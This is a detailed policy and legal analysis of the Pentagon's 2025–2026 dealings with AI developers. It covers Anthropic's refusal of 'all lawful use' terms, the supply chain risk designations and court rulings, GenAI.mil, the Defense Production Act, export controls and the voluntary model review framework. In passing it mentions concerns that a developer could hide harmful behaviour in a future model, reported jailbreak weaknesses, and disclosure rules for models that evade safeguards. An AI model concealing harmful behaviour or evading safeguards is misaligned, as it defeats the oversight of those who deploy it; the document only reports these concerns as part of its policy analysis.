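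Contracts are also hard to enforce quickly. The government decides at the moment of use what the law allows, and a supplier that disagrees may wait months or years for a remedy. The supplier can end the contract only after the disputed use, and even then it may be unable to withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

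The Pentagon says it must be able to use the software it buys for all lawful purposes. The White House memorandum gives the fullest argument for letting the government decide how the software is used. It describes a line of accountability running from "our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the people who carry out missions. Voters can remove a president but have no such power over a software company. A supplier also knows little about a particular operation, and soldiers could be in danger if it switched off a model they relied on. If every supplier set its own limits, a headquarters that used several models would have to follow several sets of rules. Altman accepted part of this argument when he told OpenAI's employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

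Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, interpret the memorandum as also requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

The two positions partly agree. Tillipman does not want suppliers to make the rules either, and she calls on Congress and the courts to answer these questions. The harder issue is whether existing law makes "any lawful use" a safe standard, since the law may not anticipate what AI makes practical, such as combining commercial records on millions of people. Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Without such limits, the executive branch decides what most contract terms allow. A supplier's filters may then be one of the few checks that can stop a use before it happens, although unelected engineers design them.

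### GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform

Most military staff are more likely to encounter commercial AI in office work than in targeting. Hegseth announced the launch of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, on 9 December 2025. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that it started with Google's Gemini and could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

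GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is a large share of the Pentagon's staff, but far fewer use it intensively. Harper (2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*) reports about half a million "power users", equal to roughly a quarter of that week's users.

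Other models took longer to arrive. OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). It went live nearly seven months later, on 31 August (Oliverio, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). The launch followed months of security testing, according to Tucker (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). xAI's Grok joined at the same time (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

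The most favourable account of the platform is CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), by Joshua Marcuse, director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector. He reports that users have built 100,000 custom agents (AI programs that carry out tasks) and processed more than 11 million documents, and argues that the Pentagon is ahead of most large companies in putting AI to use. Google supplied the platform's first model and has an interest in showing that the platform succeeded.

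Marcuse's best example of progress is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. A year earlier, he writes, many suppliers planned to charge the government for new versions, if they planned to provide them at all. A same-day release easily meets Hegseth's 30-day target. But it is only one release, and the long wait for ChatGPT shows that adding a new supplier can take much longer than updating an existing one.

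*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and says it lets them do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API (a way for other programs to use its models), did not work inside an email inbox and offered no way to build agents.

The last complaint seems to contradict Marcuse's figure of 100,000 agents. Vincent's article also shows military trainers teaching sailors to build agents in July 2026, so some users could build them. Marcuse was counting agents that people make with tools requiring little or no programming. The official may have wanted more capable agents that need an API, or may not have known about the tools. Neither account shows how much useful work the agents do.

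### Influence over the frontier or over a delivered version?

The Pentagon wants models adapted to its needs, but it also wants the newest ones almost immediately. These aims conflict because a special version takes time to train and test, and the developer may have to repeat the work for each new model. Marcuse suggests that companies reconsider keeping separate products for commercial and government customers. He also wants the Pentagon to rely more on ordinary commercial data centres, which could help it get enough computing power and would probably benefit Google. Both changes would mean the military accepting more of what developers already provide to everyone else.

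To influence the frontier itself, the Pentagon would have to change the models that other customers use. For example, a developer might add an ability to its main model at the military's request, or collect different training data after a military briefing. The public record contains no clear case of this, but it does not rule one out. The government redacted several items that the Pentagon later added to the contracts, and an informal conversation with an engineer might leave no trace in a contract.

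There is much better evidence that military buyers can influence the version they receive. Developers have put models on classified networks, made custom versions and sent engineers to help. Google and OpenAI have also allowed all lawful uses, though OpenAI set additional limits. Broader permission requires almost no engineering, so a small customer can expect to win this kind of concession as long as the supplier's other customers and employees do not object too strongly.

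## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test of bargaining power

Anthropic could have permitted every lawful use of its models with almost no engineering work, but it refused. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened penalties much larger than the loss of a contract, and Anthropic still refused. The Pentagon has since moved most of its classified work to other companies' models, and the two sides have been in court since March.

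### Anthropic's position before the dispute

Anthropic reached classified networks before its rivals. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software contractor Palantir, according to a California court's preliminary injunction ruling. In early 2026 Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems. A senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

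Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the military policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance and made the July 2025 agreement with it.

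The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Between December and early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

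Amodei objected to autonomous warfare mainly because he did not think Claude was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Why the Pentagon feared a veto

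Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but he objected to a company having the final say over a lawful operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander facing a swarm of attacking drones might not have time for that call.

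The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's part in the raid, and Michael wrote that the inquiry raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic denied raising concerns about the raid, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

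Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over its lawful uses.

Anthropic had little technical power to enforce its limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model that was already running on the Pentagon's systems. It could still threaten to sue or to withhold the next version. The Pentagon wants every new model within 30 days, so losing access to new versions would be a serious problem, but it would not cause a sudden disruption in the middle of a battle.

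### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

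Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

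The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day, and the Treasury and the State Department began cancelling their own use of the models.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, the same day Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

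### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to bring two cases. The table compares the cases, using the California ruling for one and a news report, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), for the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
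| Who may create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | A longer list that also includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

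Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation. The administration complied and let federal staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, although it thought that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports.

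In August Judge Lin gave her final ruling on the first designation, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth was also required to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found no evidence that he had done either. Michael supplied the risk assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own rules assign that task to its under secretary for intelligence.

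The government's explanation also changed. In a statement of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this, the government's lawyers argued that the company might hide harmful behaviour in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

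The D.C. Circuit majority took the risk from future versions more seriously. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

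Judge Henderson disagreed. She argued that "manipulate" suggests deliberate deception because it appears among words such as "sabotage". She warned that the majority's reading would leave Anthropic's likely replacement with the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking a designation.

Both courts can be right about their own statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They disagree more directly about motive. Lin relied on the insulting public announcements and on Michael's email of 4 March, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The majority could point out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected its terms. A government can want both a contract term and revenge, so evidence for one motive does not rule out the other.

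On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The request still appeared undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably hear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

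There is no public sign of a settlement, but Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government have improved. In early September the US commerce secretary said Anthropic was back in Trump's favour, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

### How well the Pentagon managed without Claude

The Pentagon had a weak outside option in February and a much better one by the autumn. On 1 May it announced its classified-network agreements with seven other companies. One of them, SpaceX, had merged with xAI and so supplied Grok. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) points out that the Pentagon did not say which products the agreements covered. Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product and Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, so the agreements did not give the Pentagon seven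 substitutes for Claude.

Three of the suppliers, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had well-known frontier models, which seem to have been enough for most of the work. According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier. The 180-day deadline for the removal had passed around the start of September, so the Pentagon was only slightly late.

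Michael described the transition as "great". He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, and the Pentagon has not published test results, costs or a list of tasks that became harder. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

The government also found it difficult to do without Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April the company announced a programme that used the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos around the same time. Rival models could replace Claude for most classified work, but agencies still wanted Mythos because it was unusually good at finding security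 flaws. Anthropic's bargaining power seems to have come more from this capability, which its rivals could not yet match, than from its existing place in military systems.

### How well Anthropic managed without the Pentagon

Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about twelve times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so losing military business did not stop the company from growing. But this growth is poor evidence that the penalties were harmless. Judge Lin blocked most of them 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and she gave the revenue figures little weight because nearly all of the growth came while her order protected the company.

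The first few weeks suggest what the full penalties might have done. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Defence contractors began looking for ways to stop using Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role.

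Anthropic still warns investors about the dispute. Its prospectus mentions possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus has to describe what might go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast. The prospectus also lists other government actions, including the export restrictions of June 2026, so it is harder to tell how much harm the Pentagon alone has done.

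Refusing also brought Anthropic some benefits. Tillipman notes that Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store during the boycott of ChatGPT. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the penalties would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks. AI researchers are scarce and can change employers easily, so their approval has some commercial value. But downloads over one weekend and signatures from rivals' staff do not show how many paying customers or employees Anthropic gained.

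### The bargaining condition, term by term

A profit-seeking supplier accepts a demand if M − C − L ≥ −P. The table applies this to Anthropic's decision in February 2026.

| Term | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| M, profit from the contract | Existing and expected Pentagon contracts were worth over $150 million a year in revenue | The profit on them, and how fast they would have grown |
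| C, cost of complying | Close to zero for engineering, because the two limits existed only in the contract | The cost to Anthropic if Claude made a lethal mistake |
| L, profit lost elsewhere | OpenAI faced a boycott and protests from staff after its deal | How many customers, employees and investors Anthropic would have lost |
| P, expected penalty | Anthropic later estimated that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars | The chance, in Anthropic's view, that the government would act and the courts would allow it |

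Suppose, for illustration, that the full penalties would have cost Anthropic $1 billion in profit, and that the company saw a 30% chance that courts would uphold them. P would then be $300 million. If M was $50 million, refusing made commercial sense as long as C and L together came to more than $350 million. That is a lot compared with the Pentagon contracts, but Anthropic might not have had to lose a large share of its other customers to lose that much. If the company saw a 90% chance instead, P would be $900 million, and C and L together would have to exceed $950 million.

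The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic made such a calculation. The company told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If its leaders would have refused whatever was at stake, the condition does not apply to them. Their refusal is consistent with either a large L or a firm principle.

The condition helps to explain why the Pentagon turned to penalties. Ending the contract put only M at risk, which was small relative to the rest of the business. Hegseth therefore threatened Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to defence contractors as well, but this threat also depended on the courts.

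### Who won?

Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted some version of the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms, and the military kept working with frontier models. Before the ultimatum, an official had told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other companies.

It is much less clear that the penalties produced this result. xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful use before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. OpenAI and Google had good reason to want the place Anthropic was about to lose, with or without a designation. OpenAI also obtained extra wording on surveillance after the penalties, when the Pentagon most needed a replacement. Ordinary competition could explain most of the rivals' cooperation. The threat also failed in its immediate purpose of getting Anthropic to accept the terms.

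Anthropic showed that a developer with many other customers can refuse its country's armed forces and keep growing. It kept both limits and won in California, but it lost its position as the only frontier supplier on classified networks, and one designation remains in force. Its refusal also did not prevent the military from using AI in the two ways Anthropic objected to, since the Pentagon can now ask other suppliers. Anthropic has largely succeeded in keeping Claude out of those uses but has so far had little effect on military policy.

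The dispute clearly harmed both sides, but the evidence that it harmed them severely is weak. The Pentagon had to retrain staff, test new models and rebuild software during a war, and nobody has published the cost. It may also have damaged its reputation with suppliers. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling has made contractors' position more uncertain. Yet seven companies signed classified agreements within about two months of the designation, so the treatment of Anthropic did not immediately drive suppliers away.

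The most convincing explanation is that neither side could force the other to give way because both had good enough alternatives. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months, and Anthropic could replace the Pentagon's money with commercial sales. If the ultimatum had come a year later, with several models already on classified networks, the Pentagon could simply have moved its work to another model. If it had come when Anthropic was much smaller, the same penalties might have threatened the company's survival.

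One case cannot show how often suppliers would refuse. Anthropic's founding mission made these two limits unusually important to it, and its sales were growing exceptionally fast. The dispute was also political. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a supplier on better terms with the administration might have reached a quiet compromise. There is no comparable case in which the Pentagon ended the contract without imposing penalties, so the effect of the penalties is a matter of judgement.

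The next supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon will face different threats. The government has conceded that it had no legal basis for telling defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, so that threat should now be less credible. The threat of exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain is more credible, at least until the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court decides otherwise. Exclusion would be a smaller penalty than the one Anthropic risked for a company that sells mostly to civilians, but a company that depends on military sales could lose most of its business.

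## Compelling AI companies by law

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits. A company that disobeys an order under this Act risks criminal penalties, not just a lost sale, so P in the bargaining condition is large even for a supplier that sells almost nothing to the military. Compulsion may also reduce L, because employees and customers have less reason to blame a company that had no choice.

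### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to organise American industry for the Korean War. It had seven titles, and Congress let four expire in 1953, including the one that granted the power to requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. The last column of the table gives possible applications to AI.

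| Title | What the president can do | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| I, priorities and allocations | Put government orders ahead of others, make companies accept orders, control how goods and services are distributed | Priority access to a model or to scarce chips |
| III, financial incentives | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies | Money for data centres or chip production |
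| VII, general provisions | Collect information from companies, set up voluntary agreements with industry | Reports on how developers train and test models |

Priority orders are the most common use of Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such an order would put the government first in line for a product that other customers also get. The Pentagon uses these orders regularly, including for software. When the government is buying access to AI models, they would help most if the developer were short of computing power and had to ration access. They might be even more useful for getting chips for the military's own data centres, which compete with cloud companies for them.

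Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise hardly used it since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to rule on its limits.

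The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These findings would have been easier to justify for Claude in February 2026, when it was the only frontier model on classified systems, than after the Pentagon moved to its rivals.

Under Title III, the government pays companies, so it is closer to procurement than to compulsion. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027. The largest purposes that the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals ($6.8 billion), strategic materials ($6.4 billion) and missiles and munitions ($5.6 billion).

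President Biden used Title VII in his 2023 executive order on AI to require developers to report on their training activities, their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Republicans criticised this as overreach, and the order is no longer in force.

### Is the Act in force?

The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding law, proposed the extension to 11 December. The stopgap became law on 2 September, according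 to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes unrelated to weapons, including vaccines, baby formula and clean energy. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it for munitions and their supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In October his administration announced up to $150 million in Title III funding for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

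In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for H.R. 7688, a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit priority orders to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit might not restrain a determined president much, since the president declares national emergencies. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

### Can the Act change what a model does?

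The legal arguments depend on what the government demands. Priority access to a model on its normal terms raises few legal problems. Demanding the same model without the limits in the developer's usage policy is more contentious. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this is most likely what the Pentagon wanted in February for Anthropic's model, Claude.

The government could argue that these limits are only terms of sale, because Claude has the same weights and abilities with or without them. On this view, the president could set different terms under his power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, so a version without them is a product it does not sell. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms, but the Commerce Department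 can overrule the rejection. Rozenshtein considers the question open, though he thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

An order to train a different model would be much harder to defend. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies produce unfamiliar products, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that this power would require clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of presidents who claim sweeping economic powers from ambiguous laws, and struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for this reason. The government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology and might cover retraining.

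The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not given the government that power. But the FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act, so the government would have a stronger case if it used the Act against an AI developer.

Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's choices about what its model will say are editorial choices, an order to remove safeguards might force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic decisions about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. In October, Vagle (2026) still considered it unclear whether model weights are speech, in *A First Amendment Approach to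 Regulating AI Model Weights*.

Even if the government lawfully ordered a company to retrain a model, the retrained model might be poor. Reluctant engineers could do less than their best, and the government would struggle to prove it, whereas it can check whether a factory has delivered 1,000 tonnes of aluminium.

### The threat of February 2026

AP reported that some experts said using the Act to override a company's limits would be unprecedented. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign the "safety architecture" of its product. That probably overstates the demand, since the two limits in dispute existed only in the contract.

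Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give in. A company that wanted to resist would probably have obeyed under protest and asked a judge to suspend the order, which can happen within days. He also noted that the ultimatum was contradictory, because Hegseth was calling Claude a security risk while threatening to treat it as essential to national defence.

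Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea and chosen the supply chain risk designation instead. An order would have kept the Pentagon dependent on a supplier it distrusted, and OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic the same day. The threat is therefore little evidence of whether the Act would work, though it did not change Anthropic's mind.

### How export controls stopped two models

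On 12 June the government used a different power against Anthropic. The company had recently released Mythos 5 and a publicly accessible version of it, Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). That night Anthropic disabled them for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

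According to Anthropic, the government was worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against misuse. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models had them too. The government published neither the order nor its reasons.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the June directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The directive went much further because it covered every foreign national, for models that had previously needed no export licence.

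Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement in a letter of 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company warns in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, Business Standard reports.

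Critics suspected that the order was revenge for the dispute over military use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model had seriously frightened officials, and describes the order as the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic believes that a government should be able to block unsafe AI, but not in this way. Security seems to have been at least part of the reason, since OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, also had to restrict a new model within two weeks.

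### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, citing Axios, reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

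Both episodes followed an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes how it should work:

1. The government uses classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government up to 30 days to assess a covered model.
3. The developer then shares the model with trusted partners.
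4. The public usually gets it after that, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days for the assessment. The final order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not have imposed one through the order, because it does not rely on a statute and courts would quickly have blocked the requirement. The export order of 12 June showed that the administration could keep a model off the market by other means.

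The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in Lawfare that the result is in practice a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

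Conner had explained the reasoning more fully for the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that companies have seen what happened to Anthropic and now wait for approval before they release a model. He worries that a president could secretly favour a company or demand changes to a model's outputs. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's technology policy, had reached much the same conclusion in June, calling the system "de facto involuntary licensing".

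The bargaining condition helps to explain why OpenAI agreed. A 12-day wait was a minor burden, while refusing might have led to an order like the one that closed two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks. OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's security concerns, so its agreement does not prove it acted out of fear. Still, a company that expects punishment for refusing has much less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. In one respect, developers are worse off than under ordinary licensing, which would normally give them published rules and a way to appeal.

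### Bills before Congress

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would give the Pentagon more information about the models it buys. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose their security measures, who can access their model weights, and any "concerning" model behaviour, such as evading safeguards. They would also have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours and important weaknesses within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still correct.

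Which contracts count depends on how officials measure the $100 million. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, would count if they used its ceiling, but not if they used the small amount the Pentagon had committed by March 2026. A developer could also avoid these duties by keeping its military contracts small.

Other proposals would apply whether or not a company sells to the military. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast a model's abilities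 grow. None had become law by early December 2026.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Such a law would make the government's threats more predictable. It might also make them more credible, since a developer would have less hope of winning in court.

### What each power can do

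The table compares the existing powers and the pending bills.

| Power | Stop a release | Delay it | Inspect a model | Redirect supply | Specify a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | No | Other customers may wait | No | Yes | No |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | Untested | Untested | No | Yes, but rarely used | Disputed |
| Financial incentives (Title III) | No | No | No | Can add supply | Only if a company accepts the money |
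| Information gathering (Title VII) | No | No | Through company reports | No | No |
| Export controls | Yes, in June 2026 | Yes | Indirectly | No | Indirectly |
| Voluntary framework | Not formally | Up to 30 days or more | Yes | No | No |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | No | No | Through company reports | No | No |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Indirectly |

The government can block a model much more easily than it can get the one it wants. One letter took Anthropic's best models off the market, but no existing law clearly lets the Pentagon order a developer to make a model that reads sonar recordings or refuses fewer military requests. Blocking a model can still influence its design if officials agree to lift the restriction once the developer fixes a particular fault. In June, however, the Commerce Department never said publicly what Anthropic would have to change.

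A defence ministry does not control all of these powers. The Commerce Department runs export controls, and its aims may conflict with the Pentagon's. Blocking a frontier model also denies it to American companies and may delay the military's access to the newest version.

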